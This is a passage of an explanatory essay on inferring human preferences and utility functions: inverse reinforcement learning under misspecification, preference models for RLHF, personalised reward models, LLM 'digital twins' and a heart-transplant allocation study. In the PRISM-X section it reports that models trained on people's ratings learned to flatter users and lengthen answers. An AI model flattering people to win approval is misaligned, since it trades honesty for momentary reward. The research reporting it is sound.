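A small mistake about patience can also do a lot of damage. Suppose exercising gives Anna one reward today and another tomorrow, while staying home gives her nothing. A discount factor of 0.90 means tomorrow's reward counts 90% as much as today's. The table shows four pairs of rewards that each make exercise worth 1 to her at that factor.

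| Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value of exercise at 0.90 | Value of exercise at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −89 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −899 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |
| 901 | −1,000 | 1 | 11 |

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 cannot tell these pairs apart by watching Anna. Suppose the analyst chose the third pair, but her real factor is 0.89. An assistant that combined this estimate with her real factor would conclude that she hates exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the assumed and real factors, however small, can cause such errors, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. Studies of human patience produce a wide range of discount factors, so an analyst is unlikely to have exactly the right one.

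If the assistant used the wrong factor as well as the wrong rewards, it would still give Anna good advice about exercising, because the errors would cancel out. Its advice could be badly wrong if she were offered a pill that removed tomorrow's after-effects. An assistant with the right factor could also get this wrong, because it can't tell the two rewards apart by watching her exercise. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models guarantees a correct estimate once the consequences of actions change, even if the model of the person is perfect.

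Mistakes about an action's consequences have the same effect. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid where trying to move right is equally likely to take it straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives it 1 point for each of these moves, while another takes away a point for going straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. The average is 1 in both cases, so the agent tries to move right under either. On firm ground, where it always goes straight, it would still gain a point by moving right under the first reward function, but it would lose one under the second and so avoid the move. An observer who mistook the slippery grid for firm ground could therefore conclude that the agent wants to go straight right when it would rather not.

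These are worst cases, and the most extreme ones need huge rewards that almost cancel out. If the analyst of Anna's exercise rules out rewards above 10 or below -10, changing the factor from 0.90 to 0.89 alters the value of exercise by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that such limits might avoid some of their negative results, but the true rewards must lie within the limits. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors and better models reduced them. Improving a choice model is therefore worthwhile in practice, even though the theory does not guarantee that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct estimate.

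### Judging results or decisions

Developers often ask people to compare two short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot at work. They usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, but people may instead prefer the one with better decisions.

In a simple driving game, each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On one path it makes three moves towards the goal, and on the other it makes three moves away and picks up two coins.

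| | Towards the goal | Away, for the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −3 | −1 |
| Most it can still earn | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible final score | 45 | 41 |
| Shortfall from the best route | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by points so far | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by shortfall | 98% | 2% |

In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) found that the shortfall model predicted people's preferences better than the usual model did. They call the shortfall "regret", though it measures the driver's imperfect decisions rather than the harm from a wrong estimate. The reward functions produced by the shortfall model also led to behaviour that matched people's goals more closely.

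An analyst who uses the wrong rule here may mistake a means for an end. If people prefer paths that lead towards the goal, but the analyst thinks they are comparing points earned so far, the analyst will conclude that driving near the goal is rewarding in itself. A vehicle built on this estimate might circle the goal without ever reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the same argument about everyday choices. Someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age, so the choice reflects rewards expected later. The paper shows that standard methods can attribute the value of these later rewards to the choice itself, with severe results.

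Even when people do compare stretches by total points, their answers may not determine the reward function. Suppose every stretch they compare has three moves. Adding 2 points to every move adds 6 to both totals, so their answers can't show whether a move loses or earns 1 point. If moves earn points, the vehicle should drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that in several settings, unlimited answers based on total points can leave the reward function undetermined, while unlimited answers based on shortfall determine it up to differences that don't matter.

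The shortfall model has its own weakness, since it requires the person to know roughly what the best decisions would have been. An analyst can often avoid the issue by asking about complete outcomes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two models agree when both stretches begin in the same place and run to the end, with nothing left to chance. Armstrong's short questions often describe unfinished situations, such as being offered a job, so people's answers may depend on what they expect to happen next.

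### Changing the answers to fit the model

Analysts normally change the model to fit the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make people's answers fit the model. They taught people how a driving game awards points, then tried to get them to answer according to either the points earned so far or the shortfall from the best possible play.

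The researchers used three methods. They showed some participants the relevant number next to each path. They taught others to calculate it and had them practise on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on 12. For a third group, they changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to count points so far, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to consider the shortfall, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

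The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's answers, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People in each group | Points so far | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, then testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
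| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's answers fitted the shortfall better in all four experiments, which supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues. Showing people the number worked well but is useless in practice, because the analyst would need to know the person's reward function already to calculate it. Training also worked, except when people learned the shortfall rule in one game and had to apply it in another. These people found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to count points, so they may have been tired.

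Answers that fit the model better did not always produce a better estimate. People trained to count points so far gave answers that led to worse reward functions than untrained people's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's problem of undetermined rewards. Training people in the shortfall rule improved the estimates, as did both changes of wording, even though asking about decision-making had not made the answers fit the shortfall rule any better.

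Rewording a question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping people would consider where each path ended up. Instead, the answers moved significantly closer to a rule based on the quality of the decisions.

The training and rewording groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people who failed checks of attention or understanding, including 33 of the 60 in the main rewording experiment. The results therefore show that wording and training can change answers, but give only a rough idea of how much.

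Training may change the person to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could make this distinction because they had supplied the points, but with someone's own values, there is no separate list to check against. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trained to count points so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in the shortfall rule rated theirs at 6.3. An analyst who trained people to count points would therefore get tidy answers based on a rule that many of them only partly agreed with.

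Changing the question seems much less intrusive than the training, which told people that their preference was incorrect. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and a more precise wording may only clarify what the analyst wants to know. The training also conflicts with Armstrong's rule that questions should disturb existing views as little as possible. If it changes the comparison in a person's head, it has changed the preference by Armstrong's definition.

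Asking people to judge both results and decisions may be better than training them to judge only one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that an analyst can learn from judgments of results that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence that the person preferred one option to the others they considered, so the analyst has to know what those were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches the eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer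 peanuts.

A wrong model of the person can reverse the estimate. Suppose Ben's utilities are 1 for espresso, 0.8 for tea, 0.3 for instant coffee and 0 for sour milk. The office kitchen has only instant coffee and sour milk, and he takes the coffee. An observer wants to know whether Ben has these utilities or the opposite ones, which run from 0 for espresso to 1 for sour milk. The table uses the logit formula with σ = 0.2.

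| Options the observer assumes | Chance of instant coffee with Ben's utilities | Chance with the opposite utilities | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant coffee and sour milk | 82% | 18% | Ben's utilities, by 4.5 to 1 |
| Instant coffee, tea and espresso | 2% | 90% | The opposite, by 42 to 1 |
| All four drinks | 2% | 18% | The opposite, by 8 to 1 |

The second row is the worst because Ben seems to have chosen the worst drink available. Including the sour milk makes the mistake less severe because the observer then knows that Ben turned down something worse.

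Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people showing a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava. They measured regret against what the robot would have done if it had known the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
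| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options did no harm. But in the last row, a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7.

The first two rows cancel out because, if a person would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options, mistaking the first set for the second does exactly as much harm as mistaking the second for the first does good. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

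Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming that the person considered too many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But they mostly drew the sets of options at random, whereas real people overlook options for particular reasons. In a test of one such bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and ignored a path that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67.

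Direct questions reduce this problem because the analyst lists the options. But people may skim the description of one option or imagine an alternative that the analyst didn't mention. Someone asked to choose between walking home in the rain and taking the bus may be thinking of calling a friend for a lift. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot check with the person when a choice looks implausible, and an analyst can do the same by asking what else the person considered.

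## Can other people's data or a language model fill the gaps?

So far, the analyst has used only data from Anna herself. She can answer only a tiny fraction of the questions that Armstrong's synthesis calls for, but other people have already answered many similar ones. The analyst could fill the gaps using their answers or a language model's predictions of hers.

### Placing a new person among shared patterns

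Borrowing works if people's utility functions are mixtures of a few shared patterns. A person's utility is then

u(outcome) = w₁ × φ₁(outcome) + w₂ × φ₂(outcome) + … + w_K × φ_K(outcome)

Each φ is a component shared by everyone, and each w is a personal weight. The additive model of a laptop had the same form, but the analyst chose its attributes. Here a computer estimates the components and everyone's weights together from many people's choices, usually with the logit formula. For a new person, it can keep the components and estimate only the weights.

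Suppose earlier data contain a sociable pattern and a quiet one. A new person, Dan, has weight w on the sociable pattern and 1 − w on the quiet one.

| Evening | Sociable pattern | Quiet pattern | Dan's utility if w = 0.5 | Dan's utility if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Concert | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Film | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

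Dan prefers a party to an evening at home, so w is above 0.5. He prefers a concert to a party, so w is below 0.6. The film has the highest utility for every w in that range, so the analyst can recommend it without asking Dan about films.

With more patterns, a few answers leave the weights uncertain. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, note that people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, averaged only 5.7 conversations each. They therefore estimate a range of positions for each person, which narrows as the person gives more answers.

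In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for good starting weights. Their program adjusts the weights to fit some of an earlier person's choices and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the components so that the weights will predict better after the next adjustment. For a new person, the program begins with those starting weights and adapts them using a few of the person's answers.

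### Tests on real and simulated people

Most tests of these models measure how often they correctly predict which of two texts a person will prefer. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on four datasets, two with real users and two with simulated users. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data, based on a small number of choices from each person. LoRe is an earlier model with shared components.

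| Data | Users | Best shared model | LoRe | Cai and colleagues | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 67.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 64.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

The simulated users in HelpSteer2 are sets of weights on a few ratings, so the formula suits them by design. Results with real people were mixed. Borrowing clearly helped with the Reddit summaries. But on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, LoRe barely beat a model that treats everyone alike, and Cai and colleagues' model did slightly worse. PerSPL gained 2.9 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

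PerSPL also learns from texts that nobody has rated. It scores each text for each person, marks those with clearly high or low scores as liked or disliked, and trains on these guesses. This requires scores that are comparable between topics, which pairwise choices don't provide. A person's preferred and rejected texts might score 101 and 100 on one topic but 1 and 0 on another, so the rejected text on the first topic would score far above the preferred text on the second. Xu and colleagues therefore push the average of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

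Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, replace the fixed components with a language model. It reads a person's past choices, writes a description of what the person seems to want in the current situation, and turns this into weighted scoring rules. They tested it on choices by 131 real users of Chatbot Arena:

| Past choices per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

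A shared model trained on the same population scored 67.2%, so personalising with only one or two examples per person made the predictions worse. Accuracy levelled off after three examples, but the personalised model still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong, and the test covered only preferences between chatbot answers. The result therefore doesn't show that three choices reveal a utility function.

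P-GenRM can also apply scoring rules based on similar people's choices. With 16 sets of rules based on a person's own choices, accuracy was 73.9%. Adding eight sets from similar people raised it to 75.9%, but adding 16 lowered it to 72.6%. With eight sets from similar people and none of the person's own, accuracy was 66.9%, about the same as the shared model's. The pattern was the same for 720 people from PRISM, which makes it more credible that other people's preferences are useful when added to a person's own but are a poor replacement for them.

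A language model can predict well without having learned what a person prefers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined models that receive a person's past choices as text. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those examples so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The examples improved accuracy on the training data, so the models were using something in them, perhaps the topics the person had asked about. Analysts who rely on such a model should run this check.

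In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people liked the results of personalisation. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person put the same request to four models, without knowing which was which, and chose the best answer.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on each person's own ratings, with shared components | 31.8% |
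| Trained on everyone's ratings pooled together | 28.5% |
| General model | 22.0% |
| General model with a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Training on people's ratings produced most of the improvement, even without personal weights. The extra gain from personal weights was borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant when people ranked the models after longer conversations. Changing tastes are unlikely to explain this weak result, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

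Both trained models also wrote longer answers and flattered people more. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose an answer by 1.57. The models had therefore partly learned what most people reward in the moment. Someone who would rather not be flattered has a meta-preference that these choices don't show.

### Learning from one person alone

The best argument against borrowing is that a few well-chosen questions may be enough for a narrow task. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) present UserAlign, which starts from scratch with each person and looks for their favourite among 20 written answers or 40 images. In each question, the person compares the current best guess with the option that could be better by the largest margin. Like the polyhedral method, UserAlign assumes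 that people make no response errors. If no preferences fit all the answers, it uses maximum likelihood instead.

The researchers recruited 960 people online for sessions of about seven and a half minutes. At the end, participants compared the method's selection with the AI model's default answer or image. The table shows how often people who followed their own tastes preferred the method's selection.

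| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Randomly chosen questions | Random selection, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food advice | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Ten comparisons about food were enough to find something that most people liked better than the default. UserAlign's advantage over random questions was clear for food but within the margin of error for images. When other participants played an assigned character, its success rate reached 89% for food and 90% for images. A short character description is probably more consistent than a real person's taste, so studies that rely on such characters may overstate how well a method works.

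UserAlign finds a good option in a small set and has to start again when the person asks about something else. Borrowing information from other sources is more useful for a utility function that must cover many kinds of outcome, because a person's answers about one kind can then inform the estimate for another.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured this advantage for a tutor that can answer in six teaching styles. The program learned the mix of student preferences from earlier sessions and started from it with each new student. This removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret that comes from showing two styles at random. But a language model played all the students, so the result shows only that borrowing from earlier students can work when students have traits in common.

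### When borrowing fails

Suppose films give Dan migraines. In the table of evenings, the film's utility is 0.5 under one pattern and 0.9 under the other, so no mixture of the two can put it below 0.5, whatever Dan answers about parties or concerts. The model cannot capture a preference that nobody in the data has, however strong it is, and the analyst will discover this one only by asking Dan about films.

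People with rare combinations of preferences have a milder form of this problem. Training usually minimises the average error, which can be low even if the model predicts a few unusual people badly. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight to the people the model predicts worst. Zhang and colleagues sorted the PRISM users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences and found that accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups. Small groups did about as well as large ones on average, which is reassuring for minorities in the data but doesn't help someone who fits none of the groups.

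The earlier data can also contain too little variety. If everyone in it had w = 0.5, the analyst would see only the average of the sociable and quiet patterns. Everyone would get the same utility from a party as from an evening at home, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect that some people love one and hate the other. Dan's answers would then be hard to interpret, because the analyst wouldn't know the two patterns he falls between.

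*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the people in the data differ in every respect that could change which option is best for someone, a simple learning method's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total regret of every method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that people are mixtures of shared components and that each person's best option is clearly better than their second best.

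An analyst can test for these failures by withholding some of a person's answers and predicting them with and without other people's data. If borrowing makes the predictions worse, the analyst should rely on the person's own answers. Puech and colleagues also built a control in which they shuffled the teaching styles separately for each student, so there were no shared preferences to borrow. If a method still appears to benefit from borrowing in such a control, the benefit must come from something other than shared preferences.

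### Predicting a named person's answers

A language model has learned much about how people's opinions and circumstances are correlated. Researchers can therefore give it information about one person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin.

The most informative study is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026). They collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, predict the participants' unseen answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

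| Basis of the prediction | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation in the table, which used interviews and surveys together, was 92% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Always giving the most common answer was already 75% as accurate, so the simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. A smaller model that also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached a raw accuracy of 75.2%, which closed about four-fifths of the gap.

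The simulations did capture something individual. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched the person's own answers 61% of the time and those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. When it had interviews and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the no-information simulation's 64% of the time.

But some of this success has little to do with preferences. The survey includes questions about circumstances, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work, and the model can infer the answer if the person mentions being a full-time student.

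Park and colleagues also had participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation based on interviews and surveys was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The two-hour interviews therefore did not improve the predictions, and the simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings. This is a serious problem for using such simulations to estimate utility, because these were the only choices in the study with money at stake.

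Other studies of digital twins have used Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the dataset's basic twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers tested.

Such accuracy figures can mislead. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies, defines accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5:

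| Twins' answers | Accuracy | Do they show who answers higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 87.5% | No |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 75% | Yes, perfectly |

The more accurate twins show nothing about how the four people differ, so the paper also reports the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) adds a check on whether the errors depend on the person's answer. If the twins' answers cluster around the average, they will be too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones.

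*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem when models predicted people's personality scores. Many configurations had a low average error only because their predictions stayed close to the population's typical scores or to the model's own typical guesses. The most convincing evidence that a model could predict individuals' scores came from GPT-4, but only for some traits.

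Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap between averages and individuals. They had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographic details and written statements of values. Even when given the person's conversations with the four chatbots, it picked their favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Yet the simulated rankings reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity almost perfectly. Newer models may do better, but good results for a group are no evidence that a simulation can predict what one person wants.

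### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can also conduct the interview. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI interviewer asked participants a fixed list of questions and made up follow-up questions as they answered. In a pilot test, its transcripts were as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers.

The open interview and the fixed questionnaire were almost equally accurate overall. The interview gave better predictions about work, religion, class and well-being, and the questionnaire gave better ones about attitudes. Using both raised accuracy by about three percentage points. An analyst who already has a good questionnaire can therefore expect a modest gain from adding an interview, mostly on subjects the questionnaire covers badly.

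The interview need not be long. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

A conversational system can also adapt the type of question to the person. In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose which questions they would like a recommendation system to ask. They preferred questions about general attributes while their wishes were vague, and concrete suggestions once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. The study does not show whether the questions people preferred also produce the most accurate estimates.

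Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals because each further exchange can create new preferences, and open conversation carries that risk. Asking people to tell their life stories is probably safer than debating their values with them, because their stories concern what has already happened. The follow-up questions are riskier, especially if the interviewer has learned to flatter.

People seem to prefer being asked. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer their preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

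### Can a predicted answer replace a real one?

Armstrong's U_H depends on H's first reaction to each of millions of questions. Simulation suits this well because an analyst can restart the simulation of H after each question, so no answer affects the next.

The predictions are not yet good enough to replace H's answers. At the 72.8% accuracy that Park and colleagues achieved, a million predicted answers would include about 272,000 mistakes. If H answered the same million questions again two weeks later, about 205,000 answers would change, but many of those changes would be random. The simulation's mistakes may be systematic, like those of a misspecified choice model. If the simulation underestimates how much H values privacy, it will probably do so in every question about privacy.

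The questions are also harder than those in the tests. Survey questions cover familiar subjects, and the model's training data includes many people's opinions on them. Some of Armstrong's hypotheticals, such as the question about Neanderthals, cover unfamiliar subjects. The synthesis also needs the strength of each preference as well as its direction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* argues that existing tests measure how well twins predict withheld answers, not how many real answers they make unnecessary.

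The analyst can check the predictions by drawing a random sample of the hypotheticals, recording what the simulation predicts and then asking H. The simulation should be more accurate than always guessing the population's most common answer, and should match H's answers almost as often as H repeats them when asked again. At one question a week, 100 questions would take almost two years, and even then, if 73 predictions were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Asking many people one question each would be much faster, but it would measure the simulation's average accuracy across people, not its accuracy for H.

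Until a simulation passes such a check, the analyst can use it to choose questions. The analyst can treat each predicted answer as a first guess and drop it if even one real answer from H contradicts it. The analyst can then use H's limited time for the questions where the simulation is least certain, or where a mistake would harm H the most.

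## What has a complete estimate looked like?

A complete estimate starts with questions to real people and ends with a decision based on their answers. Zilberstein and colleagues did all of this for heart transplants in the United States, using the hybrid method they had tested in simulations. Health economists have done something similar on a larger scale to help decide which treatments a health service should fund.

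### What should a transplant system achieve?

More patients need hearts than donors can supply, so the US has a rule for deciding who gets each heart. The current rule for adults has 68 priority tiers, based on urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. Regulators are considering a points system instead. Its designers choose the points partly by asking people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, matters more.

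Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. Someone may want recipients to live as long as possible without knowing which points system would achieve that. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole systems and used a computer to find the rule. They chose six outcomes with advice from clinicians. The table shows one of the questions and the average weights from the finished study.

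| Outcome | Range | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival among listed patients without a transplant | 50–100% | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from deprived communities | 20–80% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
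| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Average miles a heart travels | 0–1,000 | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from deprived communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call", and type a reason.

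With each outcome scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), someone with the average weights would prefer B by about 0.08. This lead comes from B's better survival rate, since its other advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. With these weights, one extra year of life per heart is worth about four percentage points of waiting-list survival, or 540 miles of travel.

The 26 people who finished the study answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Their priorities differed widely. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.16, larger than the average weight of 0.10, so a few people must have cared about this outcome far more than the rest.

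The researchers recruited through academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 participants had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern US. The researchers excluded another 22 people who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. Those people may have had different priorities, or found it tiring to compare six numbers at a time. The average weights are therefore weak evidence of what Americans want from the transplant system. Excluding the dropouts also makes the method look easier to use than it is, since almost half of the people who started did not finish.

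### Ten questions to check the answer

After estimating each person's weights, the researchers asked ten more questions, chosen at random, and compared the answers with the estimate's predictions.

| Rule for scoring the predictions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement on every answer | 75.8% |
| Exact agreement, leaving out "too close to call" answers | 80.0% |
| As above, but also forgiving errors when the estimated utilities differ by no more than 0.1 | 93.6% |

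The first rule treats "too close to call" as a claim that the two options have exactly the same utility. The estimate almost never gives two options identical numbers, so it gets nearly all of these answers wrong. People gave this answer to only 12 of the 260 questions. The most useful of the three figures leaves those 12 out. The estimate predicted 80.0% of the remaining choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

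The 93.6% is harder to interpret because guessing would score well above 50%. If half the pairs differed by less than 0.1, guessing would score 75% under this rule. The figure shows that about two-thirds of the errors occurred when the estimated utilities were close. But a difference of 0.1 can matter a lot. For someone with the average weights, the rule would accept either answer to the question above, despite the 692 deaths.

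Some of the remaining errors probably came from the participants, who may have wavered on close choices as people did in the kidney studies. Zilberstein and colleagues did not repeat questions, so we can't tell how close 80% is to the best possible score.

Ten questions are also too few to measure precisely how accurate the estimate is for any one participant. If an estimate predicts eight out of ten answers correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The check supports the method on average across the group, but anyone who wants to rely on their own estimated function would need a much longer test.

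### Did written reasons help?

A linear function cannot represent a rule such as "survival matters most until it reaches 80%". A person's written reasons might reveal such a rule, so the researchers gave three language models the person's reasons and earlier choices. They tested the models on the 13 participants who had written at least one reason. The linear function predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers.

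| Language model | Choices and reasons only | With the linear function's weights and prediction | Used only when the linear function found the options close |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

No language model beat the linear function. On ten questions for each of 13 people, the linear function gave 107 correct answers (82.3%) and the best language model gave 103 (79.2%). A difference of four answers is too small to show that the linear function is better.

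In the rest of the table, all three models did better when they received the linear function's results, so they had failed to extract some of the information in the person's choices. The person's written reasons did not make up for the missed information. Stronger models might use the reasons better, and people might write more useful ones if an interviewer asked about their priorities directly.

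The linear function was much less accurate, at about 69%, for the 13 people who gave no reasons. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that the people who explained their choices were more engaged and answered more consistently. If so, the comparison with language models used the participants whose preferences were easiest to predict.

### From weights to a policy

The researchers averaged the 26 functions into one, which assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. They then calculated how someone who knew the future would have allocated hearts from January to March 2019 to maximise this function, and trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. Finally, they simulated April to December 2019 using records of real donors and patients.

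| | Current rule | Most years gained first | New policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
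| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Estimated utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Utility as a share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last row shows that the researchers can find a good policy for a given utility function. It does not test whether that function describes what people want, because the same function both guided the new policy and scored it. If the researchers had accidentally swapped the weights on years of life and miles, the network would have learned to send hearts to nearby patients, and it could still have scored 0.95 under the same swapped weights.

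The shares also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility changes nobody's preferences but raises the current rule's share from 0.66 to 0.84. Comparing policies by how much of the possible improvement over the current rule they achieve avoids this problem. The new policy achieves 84% of that improvement. A simpler rule, which ignores the participants' answers and gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain, achieves 77%. The survey therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement, mainly through higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups.

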